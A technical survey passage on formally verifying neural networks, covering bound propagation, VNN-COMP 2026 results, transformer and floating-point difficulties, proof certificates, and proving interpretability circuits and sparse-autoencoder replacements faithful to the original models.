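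Such a network can be built from ReLU units. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - (1 - c))$ equals 1 if the example clause fails and 0 if it holds. Let the output $y_1$ be 1 minus the sum of these units, so that $y_1 = 1$ only if every clause holds. Inputs such as 0.5 could give $y_1 = 1$ without solving the puzzle, so a second output $y_2$ sums $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ over all the variables. This is 0 when every variable is exactly 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. The claim "no input gives $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that settles the claim also determines whether the puzzle can be solved.

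NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual problems are easier. In 2026, the best tools settled all 100 SAT ReLU problems, which had up to 100 variables.

### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

Most leading verifiers avoid listing cases for as long as they can. They replace each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it, then combine the lines algebraically. If a unit's input $z$ lies between −2 and 2, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{z}{2} + 1$ over the whole range. Applied to both units in the example, this gives

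$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which proves the claim without splitting. This method is called linear bound propagation. Other tools use zonotopes, regions that also preserve such cancellations, and reach the same bound of 3 here.

The claim that $y$ never exceeds 2.5 is also true, but a bound of 3 is too loose to prove it. A verifier can then use branch-and-bound, which splits one unit at a time and computes new bounds for each case. If $h_1$ is inactive, then $y = h_2$, which is at most 2, so that case needs no further work. If $h_1$ is active, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits that case on $h_2$ and finds that $y$ is at most 2 in both subcases. The proof needs three cases instead of four. In a network with thousands of units, stopping early like this can let the verifier finish a proof before it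 times out.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, combines these methods and runs them on graphics processors. The α refers to a choice in the lower bound. The line $\alpha z$ lies below $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, but some choices work better than others. In the example, $\alpha = 1$ gives $y \ge 2x_1 \ge -2$, while $\alpha = 0$ gives $y \ge 0$, which is the true minimum. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient methods, much as training adjusts weights. The β refers to multipliers that add the conditions of each split, such as "$h_1$ is active", to the bounds.

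The tightness of the bounds also depends on the network. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a theoretical result that networks can approximate a function in a form where even interval bounds work well. Building such a network is likely to take exponential effort, so the result doesn't provide a practical method. Researchers can still train networks to be easier to verify, for example by including the bounds in the training loss.

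### What verifiers solved in 2026

VNN-COMP runs every tool on hardware of equal cost. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its results on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights | Time limit | Proven | Disproven | Unsettled |
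|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft advice | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, images | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs, images | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16, images | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT, images (transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

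The 94% depends on which problems the benchmarks include, so it is not an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on a new network. Nearly a third of the problems come from safeNLP, whose two networks have only about 4,000 weights each. Without safeNLP, the share falls to 91%. The people who propose benchmarks also choose their difficulty. For CIFAR-100 and ViT, they removed the claims that a basic method could already prove. Another benchmark deliberately includes problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of that benchmark's 60 problems.

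The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every claim about VGGNet-16, though some of those claims allow changes to only a single pixel. It left more than a third of the claims about the ViT networks unsettled, although those networks are over a thousand times smaller.

Eight of the thirteen tools also gave at least one incorrect result, counting missing or invalid counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, a new tool, had 955. Agate's developer blames its total partly on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

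The true number of false proofs could be higher, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance. The organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which samples the network's outputs and has no sound way to prove a claim, received credit for 204 proofs under this rule. ACT claimed to have proved all 200 ViT problems, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so nobody can tell from the competition whether ACT's extra 77 answers are right. ACT's ten incorrect results on other benchmarks are a reason to doubt them.

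The 2025 competition had similar results on a smaller set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 main benchmarks, where α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems. The benchmarks changed between the two years, so the higher total in 2026 does not measure progress.

### From one input to all inputs

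Most of the claims in the competition are about local robustness. The verifier starts from one input $x$, often an image from a test set, and tries to prove that

$$M(x') = M(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ in every coordinate } i$$

where $M(x)$ is the class that the network chooses. In the ViT benchmark $\epsilon$ is 1/255, so each colour value of each pixel can change by one brightness level out of 256. A CIFAR image has 3,072 such values, so one proof covers up to $3^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{1466}$. No test could do that. But there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of that size, and the proof covers almost none of them. To a person, all the images it covers look the same.

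A proof for one image doesn't cover any other, so researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove robustness. Ladner and colleagues report it for six image networks trained to be provably robust. With $\epsilon$ at 2/255, one CIFAR-10 network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. With $\epsilon$ at 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so this training lowers accuracy substantially. Across the six networks, about 5% of the 60,000 images remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

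Defining a useful region is much harder for text, as the safeNLP benchmark shows. One of its networks has to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and the small network classifies a 30-number version of that vector. To define the region, the benchmark uses several rewrites of each sentence and takes the smallest box around the resulting vectors. The verifier then has to prove that the network classifies everything in the box correctly.

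α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Such a counterexample is a point in the box, and no actual sentence may correspond to it. Conversely, even where a proof succeeded, an unlisted rewording could fall outside the box. The proofs also leave out the language model that produces the vectors, which is much larger than the network being checked.

Some claims cover every possible input, but for networks with very few inputs. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a learned safety condition holds throughout a bounded set of states in control systems with two to six state variables, taking the system's dynamics into account. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving 6 and disproving 6. Splitting a region into small boxes is feasible in six dimensions but not in 3,072.

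These verifiers also need a fixed number of input variables. For example, they could check an adder network on all pairs of ten-bit lists, but they could not prove by induction that it works on lists of every length. Researchers did prove this for the extracted program.

### Why transformers are harder

A ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split. Attention contains operations that stay curved however often a verifier splits them.

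An attention head multiplies entries of a query $q$ by entries of a key $k$, and both depend on the input. If each can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the best linear bounds on the product at $q = k = 0$ allow any value from −1 to 1, although the true value is 0. Halving both ranges cuts this error to a quarter but never removes it. A verifier can keep splitting the ranges into smaller ones, but a claim that holds by a tiny margin may need far too many splits.

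The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If two scores each lie between −1 and 1, each weight can be anything from about 0.12 to 0.88. If both tokens carry the value 5, their weighted average must be exactly 5. But bounding each weight separately allows anything from 1.2 to 8.8, because separate bounds do not require the weights to add up to 1.

Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation, and if the lower bound on that standard deviation is close to zero, the bounds on the result become extremely wide. The ViT benchmark uses batch normalisation to avoid this problem, because at test time it only multiplies and shifts by fixed constants. The benchmark results therefore don't show how verifiers would perform on the normalisation in an ordinary language model.

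Depth makes all of these errors worse. For example, if two successive layers each turn $(a, b)$ into $(a + b, a - b)$, the result is $(2a, 2b)$, so the true ranges double every two layers. Interval bounds double at every layer, so after 20 layers they are 1,024 times too wide. Linear bounds are exact for this layer, but each ReLU, product or softmax adds its own error, which later layers can magnify.

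The transformers in the ViT benchmark have two or three layers with three attention heads each. For these networks, α,β-CROWN proved that a change of one brightness level in every colour value leaves the class unchanged. The competition also has a benchmark of image generators, some built with vision transformers, that have between 500,000 and 68 million weights. The task is to prove that a generated picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance, as judged by a second network. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems. However, those networks have only five inputs, each of which can vary within a small range.

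No language model in wide use has a comparable proof about its outputs. Ladner and Althoff have run a verifier on GPT-2, but only one layer at a time. They let each word's vector be any point in the region spanned by the vectors of its synonyms, then bound how far a layer of the model can differ from its replacement network. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the typical proven gap was below 1 in every coordinate, which is about as much as rewording the sentence can change the model's own values. The gap grew in later layers. Direct attacks also found larger differences there, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth.

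Verifiers do not yet scale to the full GPT-2 model, so Ladner and Althoff construct a new region at each layer from the activations that the reworded sentences produce. The results for separate layers do not combine into a guarantee about the model's next word. The NeuralSAT team is developing ZonoGPT, a method for bounding large GPT models.

SMT solvers can also search for a transformer's mistakes without trying to prove that there are none. In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) rewrote attention in basic Python so that a solver could analyze each branch the code takes. On an image classifier with a single transformer layer, they changed the network's answer in 67 cases by altering one pixel and in 6 cases by altering two. They reran the model to confirm each counterexample. If a search finds no counterexample within the time limit,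 one may still exist.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verification algorithms treat weights and activations as real numbers, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network that performs this sum can therefore behave differently on two machines that add in different orders, and a proof about real numbers covers only the result 1.

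Jia and Rinard exploited floating-point errors in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They found small changes that altered a network's answer on inputs that a complete verifier had certified as robust. They also built networks that led an incomplete verifier to certify false claims.

One response is to write verifiers that allow for rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue that existing methods are not enough. A verifier may correctly bound the network's output in exact arithmetic, despite rounding in its own calculations, and still fail to bound what the deployed network computes. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to networks they built to detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its additions, and change their behaviour accordingly.

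Those networks are deliberate attacks, but rounding also affects ordinary comparisons. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a claim on one machine and satisfy it on another. When they scored the 2025 competition by requiring counterexamples to violate the claim exactly, the tools had 62 incorrect results in total. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, more counterexamples became valid, and the total rose to 495. Most of these came from SobolBox, but NNV's count also rose from 0 to 19 and CORA's from 2 to 20.

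In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated region. If the network's output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but that counterexample could not be used against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing one reference machine makes the scores reproducible but does not settle which answer is right in borderline cases.

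A sufficiently large margin would solve the problem. The transfer condition for programs applies here too, with the exact network in place of the program, the deployed network in place of M, and $\delta$ as a bound on how much rounding changes any logit. Someone still has to prove that bound for the actual hardware and software, covering every order in which they might add the numbers. Szász and colleagues argue that this kind of verification is much harder computationally.

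### Proofs that a separate program can check

Verifiers are complicated programs, and AI sometimes writes their code. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was vibecheck, which its team produced in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track with no recorded errors, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that vibecheck is sound. If a verifier also writes out a proof, users can check the proof instead of trusting the verifier.

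For a ReLU network, such a proof can be a list of cases with some arithmetic for each. Proving that $y$ never exceeds 2.5 in the two-neuron network takes only three cases.

| Case | Inequalities to add up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ inactive | $h_2 \le \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1$, half of $x_1 \le 1$, half of $-x_2 \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |
| Both active | Twice $x_1 \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |
| Only $h_1$ active | $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |

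A checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, that each inequality is valid and that the sums are right. It doesn't have to search for the multipliers, such as "half" or "twice". Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) used the lemma to make Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, produce such proofs. A proof contains an entry for every case the verifier could not avoid, so hard problems can produce very long proofs.

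The checker can contain errors too. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) therefore rewrote Marabou's checker in the proof assistant Imandra, which let them prove it correct. In *TorchLean* (2026), George and colleagues define neural networks and the rules of 32-bit rounding in Lean, another proof assistant, and check certificates from linear bound propagation against those definitions. Someone must still check that the network defined in Lean matches the one that runs.

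VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, though its organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. For now, a claim counts as proven if a tool reports it and no competitor finds a counterexample.

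## Can a circuit be proven to match the network it was taken from?

A circuit is a neural network with some of its parts removed, so a neural network verifier can compare it with the original. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved that circuits from four small image networks stay close to the original networks in small regions around chosen images. Ladner and Althoff applied a similar method to language models, but they compared single layers with replacement networks, not whole models with circuits.

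### A circuit and its network side by side

Hadad and colleagues join the network M and the circuit C into one larger network. Both halves receive the same input, and the parts missing from C have fixed values, usually zero. The verifier then bounds how far apart the two outputs can be. A circuit is input-robust over a domain D if

$$\|C(x) - M(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

The double bars denote the size of the difference, and $\delta$ is the largest difference the researchers will accept. D consists of small boxes around a few chosen inputs, and within a box each input value can change by up to a set radius.

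The two-neuron network from the previous section shows how a test at a single point can miss errors nearby. Its output is $y = h_1 + h_2$, with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. A circuit that keeps $h_1$ and sets $h_2$ to 0 is wrong by exactly $h_2$. At the point (0.3, 0.3), $h_2$ is 0, so the circuit passes the test. But if each input can change by up to 0.1, the box of allowed inputs includes (0.4, 0.2), where $h_2$ is 0.2 and the error exceeds a tolerance of 0.1. In the same-sized box around (0, 0.5), $h_2$ is always 0, so the circuit matches the network exactly.

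Joining the two networks also gives tighter bounds than verifying each one separately. In the box around (0.3, 0.3), M and C both give outputs between 0.4 and 0.8, so the separate bounds show only that the outputs differ by at most 0.4. In the joint network, the verifier can cancel $h_1$, which both halves share, and show that they differ by at most 0.2.

### Changing the values of the removed parts

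Setting the removed parts to zero is somewhat arbitrary, since a network may never produce those values itself. Hadad and colleagues therefore define another guarantee, patching robustness. The circuit runs on a fixed input $x$, while the removed parts can take any values that they would take together on some input in a region $D'$. If $A(D')$ is the set of those values, the requirement is

$$\|C(x \mid a) - M(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } a \in A(D')$$

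To check this, the verifier runs M on a second input, which can be any point in $D'$, and copies the activations of the removed parts into the circuit.

The choice of $D'$ matters a great deal. At the point (0.5, 0), the two-neuron network outputs 1, and $h_2$ supplies half of it. If $D'$ is a box of radius 0.1 around that point, $h_2$ only varies between 0.3 and 0.7. A circuit that computes only $h_1$ and replaces $h_2$ with the constant 0.5 therefore stays within 0.2 of the network's output, even though $h_2$ contributes so much. If $h_2$ were set to zero instead, the gap at the centre of the box would be 0.5.

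Hadad and colleagues take $D'$ to be a small neighbourhood of the same image the circuit is processing, so the values given to the removed parts may still contain much of the information that determines the answer. Drawing those values from very different images would be a stricter test, but it would make $D'$ larger and verification harder.

### Results on four image networks

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its parts one at a time, working back from the last layers and removing a part only if the remaining circuit still passes a test. In the ordinary version, the test compares the circuit and the network only on the chosen images. In the certified version, the verifier α,β-CROWN must prove that they stay close throughout the boxes around those images.

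The researchers tried both versions on networks that recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and on one that predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway (TaxiNet). The removable parts were single neurons in the MNIST network. In the others, they were convolutional filters, which detect a small pattern anywhere in an image. The table gives average circuit sizes and search times for input robustness.

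| Benchmark | Parts in network | Size, ordinary | Ordinary circuits that held over the region | Size, certified | Time, ordinary | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the certified circuits matched the network throughout the region, because the search never removes a part without a proof. They were only 2% to 26% larger than the ordinary ones. The main drawback was the search time, which on CIFAR-10 was about 50 minutes per circuit, or 41 seconds for each of the 72 filters.

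The ordinary search is a weak comparison because it tested each circuit on only three images. A search that also looked for bad points elsewhere in the boxes would probably have rejected many of the faulty circuits, and would have taken much less time than a proof.

Each circuit is also certified only within the boxes around its own three images, which in the classification tasks all belong to one class. It may not match the network on a fourth image, even one from the same class. Widening the boxes soon makes the circuits less useful, because a circuit that contains nearly the whole network explains very little. When Hadad and colleagues raised the radius on MNIST from 0.005 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8 out of 34. On TaxiNet, when they doubled the radius to 0.01, the average circuit contained 7.9 of the 8 filters.

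For patching robustness, the researchers compared certified circuits with ones found by setting the removed parts to zero or to their averages. The uncertified circuits were robust over the patching region in 33% to 63% of cases, excluding those where the verifier ran out of time on them, which happened in 31% of cases on CIFAR-10. The certified MNIST circuits were smaller, with 17 neurons instead of 19 or 20. On CIFAR-10, where the tolerance was a strict 0.1, the certified circuits kept 66 of the 72 filters.

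### What the bound says about the network's choice

The transfer condition requires every logit of the circuit to be close to the network's, and the circuit's top answer to lead by more than $2\delta$. In the three classification tasks, the main experiments bound the difference only for the correct class's logit. Suppose the network M gives the correct class a logit of 5 and a rival class 3, while the circuit C gives them 4 and 6. The correct class's logit differs by only 1, within the tolerance of 2 used for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but C's top answer is the rival.

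Hadad and colleagues also tried two other tests on MNIST.

| What must hold throughout the region | Ordinary circuits that held | Size, ordinary | Size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct class's logit stays within 2 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| The top class keeps a lead over the runner-up | 73.0% | 5.2 | 12.0 |
| Every logit stays within 4 | 6.0% | 25.6 | 28.1 |

Keeping the top class ahead of the runner-up is close to what a safety proof needs, and it allows the smallest circuits. However, this test does not rule out a third class overtaking both. Bounding every logit satisfies half of the transfer condition, but with a tolerance of 4, the circuit's top class must lead by more than 8 to guarantee that the network has the same top class. Circuits found with this bound also kept 28 of the 34 neurons on average, so a program extracted from one would not be much simpler than the network.

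### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Researchers want small circuits because they are easier to understand and to turn into code. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" for such circuits. Their example is a network that takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs the exclusive or (XOR) of six parts, $v_1$ to $v_6$. The parts compute $v_1 = x_2$, $v_2 = v_3 = x_1$ and $v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2$, while $v_6$ is always 0. Two equal bits cancel under XOR, so the network outputs $x_2$. A circuit matches the network if it also outputs $x_2$ on all four possible inputs.

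| Kind | Requirement for a matching circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks the match | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the match | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks the match | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

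All six parts form a quasi-minimal circuit because removing $v_1$ breaks the match, even though $v_6$ is unnecessary. (Hadad and colleagues use $v_1$ to $v_5$ as their example. That circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its parts breaks the match, although they describe it as not minimal in any stricter sense.) The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ is locally minimal, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together preserves the match because they cancel. The circuit $v_2, v_4$ is subset-minimal because removing any group of its parts breaks the match, even though it is twice the size of the circuit containing only $v_1$.

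The last two circuits also suggest different programs. One copies $x_2$, and the other computes $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, then combines them. Both always give the correct output, so even a proof that a circuit is subset-minimal does not show that it is the only correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues found the same problem on a much larger scale.

### When greedy removal finds a subset-minimal circuit

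Removing parts one at a time works badly on this network. The search can remove $v_6$, but removing any one of the remaining parts then changes the output. It ends with five parts, whatever order it tries them in, although $v_1$ alone would be enough.

The search fails because adding a part to a matching circuit can stop it from matching. The circuit $v_1$ matches, but adding $v_2$ makes the output $x_2 \oplus x_1$, which doesn't match. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if any circuit containing a matching circuit also matches. They prove that greedy removal always finds a subset-minimal circuit when the test is monotonic.

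To prove this, suppose the search returned a circuit C even though a smaller circuit inside it also matched. Then C has a part that the smaller circuit does not contain. When the search tested removing that part, the remaining parts included the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they also matched. The search would therefore have removed the part, which contradicts its being in C.

Hadad and colleagues then give conditions under which a test for both input and patching robustness is monotonic. The patching region must contain the input region, which is easy to arrange. The network's activations in the patching region must also be "closed under concatenation". That is, if some parts of the network take certain values on one input and other parts take certain values on another, a single input in the region must produce all of those values at once.

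A network with several layers can almost never satisfy this closure condition. It would require a single image to produce the first-layer values from one image and the value of a second-layer neuron from another. The first layer determines that neuron's value, so this is possible only if the neuron has the same value on both original images. Read literally, closure therefore requires every neuron after the first layer to be constant throughout the region. The test may still be monotonic on a particular network for other reasons, and the problem does not affect the proofs that circuits match their networks. But the theorem does not establish that greedy removal finds subset-minimal circuits in ordinary deep networks.

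Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest possible circuit by searching for blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every matching circuit must include at least one. If $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c\}$ are blocking sets, every matching circuit must contain $a$ and at least one of $b$ and $c$, so it has at least two parts. When the test is monotonic, the smallest collection that includes a part from every blocking set is the smallest matching circuit.

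The experiment covered 50 MNIST images and checked groups of up to three neurons, which took thousands of verifier calls per image. No greedy circuit was smaller than the resulting lower bound, and some matched it exactly. In one excluded run, an extreme case of removed parts still determining the answer, the method returned a circuit with no parts. Every neuron took its value from a nearly identical image, and those values alone kept the answer within the tolerance of 2.

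### How hard it is to find and check a circuit

A network with 72 removable filters has $2^{72}$ possible circuits, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which is too many to check one by one. How many checks a search needs depends on the kind of minimality it aims for. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham introduced quasi-minimal circuits and a binary search for finding one in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). The search lists the parts and repeatedly halves the range containing the point at which removing one more part would break the match.

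At 41 seconds per check, a binary search over 72 filters would take about 5 minutes (about 7 checks), and a single greedy pass would take about 50 minutes (72 checks). Repeating the greedy pass until no single filter can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but could take up to about 30 hours (2,628 checks). None of the three methods guarantees a subset-minimal circuit unless the test is monotonic. Hadad and colleagues cite several works, including one by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, showing that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable to compute.

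Even checking one circuit can be as hard as verifying an arbitrary ReLU network. To test whether such a network's output $y$ is ever positive on D, we can add a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ and make it the new output. A circuit with this neuron set to zero always outputs 0, so it matches the enlarged network exactly on D if and only if $y$ is never positive there. A fast method for checking every circuit would therefore also answer every question of this kind quickly. The NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues makes such a method very unlikely.

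### Certificates based on sampling

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee from the one its title suggests. Researchers usually find a circuit using example inputs that show the behaviour of interest, and different examples may produce a different circuit. The paper's method certifies that researchers would still select the same parts after a limited number of changes to the examples.

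The method deletes examples at random, runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm on those that remain, and repeats this many times. It certifies that a part of the network belongs in the circuit if the algorithm nearly always includes it, and that the part does not belong if the algorithm nearly always leaves it out. Otherwise, the method abstains.

Randomly deleting examples limits how much any one example can affect the circuit. Suppose each run deletes each example with 90% probability, and the algorithm includes a certain attention head in 95% of runs. Adding one new example leaves 90% of runs unchanged, because they delete it. The head therefore still appears in at least 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of runs. If the rule is to include every part that appears in more than 80% of runs, the new example cannot remove this head from the circuit.

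A stable answer can still be wrong. An algorithm that returned the same ten attention heads for every set of examples would be perfectly stable, even if those heads had nothing to do with the behaviour. The certificate is useful evidence that a circuit isn't an accident of the chosen examples, but it doesn't bound the difference between the circuit C and the network M on any input.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measures how well an explanation matches a network, but it gives statistical confidence bounds rather than a proof. Researchers change activations, check whether the network responds as the explanation predicts, and estimate how often it does. The bounds remain valid even if the researchers look at results as they arrive and stop whenever they like. Because the method only requires running the network, Asiaee could apply it to a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model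 that a verifier can't handle as a whole. Like the random testing described earlier, the method doesn't rule out rare exceptions.

### Language-model layers and their replacements

Ladner and Althoff prove a bound that allows no exceptions, but only for one layer at a time. They study two kinds of replacement network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns the residual vector $h$ into a list of features, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from the list. A transcoder (TC) uses a similar list of features to imitate the output of an MLP. Either one is $\delta$-equivalent to its layer over a region $R$ of residual vectors if, for every $h$ in $R$,

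$$\|h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta$$

respectively. The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ means the largest difference in any coordinate, and GPT-2's vectors have 768 coordinates.

An SAE with a small $\delta$ keeps most of the information in the residual vector but does not show how the model computed it. A transcoder with a small $\delta$ approximates a step of the computation itself, so it is closer to what someone extracting a program needs.

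As with circuits, the verifier analyses the layer and its replacement together. The replacement networks for GPT-2 have 24,576 features, which would make this slow, so Ladner and Althoff combine the matrices before and after the features into one much smaller matrix. With this change, a typical check of one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. For each sentence, an attack searches for the largest gap it can find, and the verifier proves an upper limit on the gap for all vectors in the region. The true largest gap lies between the attack's result and the proven limit.

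GPT-2's gaps grew in later layers and were generally larger for transcoders, which have to imitate a calculation instead of rebuilding their input. The same method worked on the larger Llama 3.2 1B. The typical worst-case gap for its layer-1 SAE was between 0.055 and 0.225 when the researchers replaced one word with a synonym, and between 0.19 and 1.94 when they had a language model rephrase the sentence.

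### Training a replacement network to be verifiable

Ladner and Althoff also retrained GPT-2's layer-6 SAE with an extra penalty on the range of errors that the verifier could not rule out. This lowered the proven gap by about 90% on the regions built from reworded sentences. The SAE also became sparser, using an average of 14 features per input instead of 74, but it was slightly less accurate on the original sentences.

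The gap was still large after retraining. The median proven bound was about 50, whereas the rewordings typically moved a coordinate by no more than about 0.7 from the centre of the region. The results for boxes of fixed size show how quickly the bound grows.

| Radius of the box | Median proven gap, original SAE | Median proven gap, retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
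| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining helped on every box except the smallest, where it made the bound worse. The figures in the last row are too large to be very informative about the SAE.

A bound on $\delta$ also doesn't guarantee that the same features stay active. Ladner and Althoff therefore checked which of the 20 strongest features for a sentence must remain in the top 20 throughout the region. The verifier computes the lowest and highest value each feature can take. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. After retraining, only 2 or 3 of the 20 were certain to stay.

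The other 17 or 18 features do not necessarily change. The region is a box around the vectors that the rewordings produced, so it also contains vectors that perhaps no sentence produces. Some features may change, though, because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to rewording. In either case, there is no proof that a program that branches on one of these features would take the same branch after the sentence is reworded.

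Stable features would not be enough without the bound on $\delta$, because they might carry no information about the model. Ladner and Althoff give the example of a replacement network that always outputs the same safe features, whatever the model is doing.

### Why the layer results do not combine

Each proof assumes that the vector entering a layer lies in the box built from the reworded sentences. To connect the proofs for two layers, Ladner and Althoff would have to prove that the earlier layer maps every vector in its own box into the next layer's box. For example, if a coordinate leaving the earlier layer could be anywhere from −5 to 5, but the next layer's proof covers only −1 to 1, that proof doesn't apply to most of the possible range.

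At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small, but enlarging them loosens the bounds. In the table, increasing the radius fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, raised the retrained SAE's proven gap about 190-fold. More computing time might tighten the bounds. Ladner and Althoff also suggest that a developer could retrain parts of the language model so that its layers spread their inputs less. The proof would then apply to the retrained model, so the developer would have to deploy that one.

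Even if all the boxes fitted together, the result would be a separate error bound for each layer. Predicting the model's next word from the replacement networks would also require knowing how errors grow through later layers, because the transfer condition applies to the error that reaches the logits. For example, if one replacement is wrong by 0.1 and the next layer can triple that error before its own replacement adds another 0.1, the total can reach 0.4 after two layers.

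Ladner and Althoff also point out that even if $\delta$ is small, a replacement network may have no feature for a dangerous concept. Neither a reviewer reading its features nor a program built from them would then detect that concept in the model.

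## Can a circuit be proven to match a symbolic program?

A certified circuit can stay close to its network and still be unreadable, so the next step is to prove that the circuit does the same thing as a program people can read. In the single-author preprint *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani proves this for circuits that close quotation marks and brackets. The largest network in the July 2026 version is the size of GPT-2 small. To verify a circuit at that size, Somani had to rebuild part of the network, and the proof covers a list of 1,280 prompts.

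### Four properties of a circuit

Somani describes a circuit by its edges. Each edge carries the output of one part of the network, such as an attention head or an MLP layer, to another. Deleting an edge replaces the output it carries with zero. Let $C \setminus e$ be the circuit $C$ without edge $e$, and let $d_T$ again be the choice among the candidate tokens.

| Property | What must hold |
|---|---|
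| Equivalence | For every $x$ in $D$, $d_T(C,x) = P(x)$ |
| Invariance | If $x$ and $x'$ in $D$ differ only in irrelevant ways, $d_T(C,x) = d_T(C,x')$ |
| Edge necessity | For every edge $e$, some $x$ in $D$ gives $d_T(C,x) \neq d_T(C \setminus e, x)$ |
| Robustness | For every $x$ in $D$, moving each coordinate of the final residual vector by up to $\epsilon$ leaves the choice unchanged |

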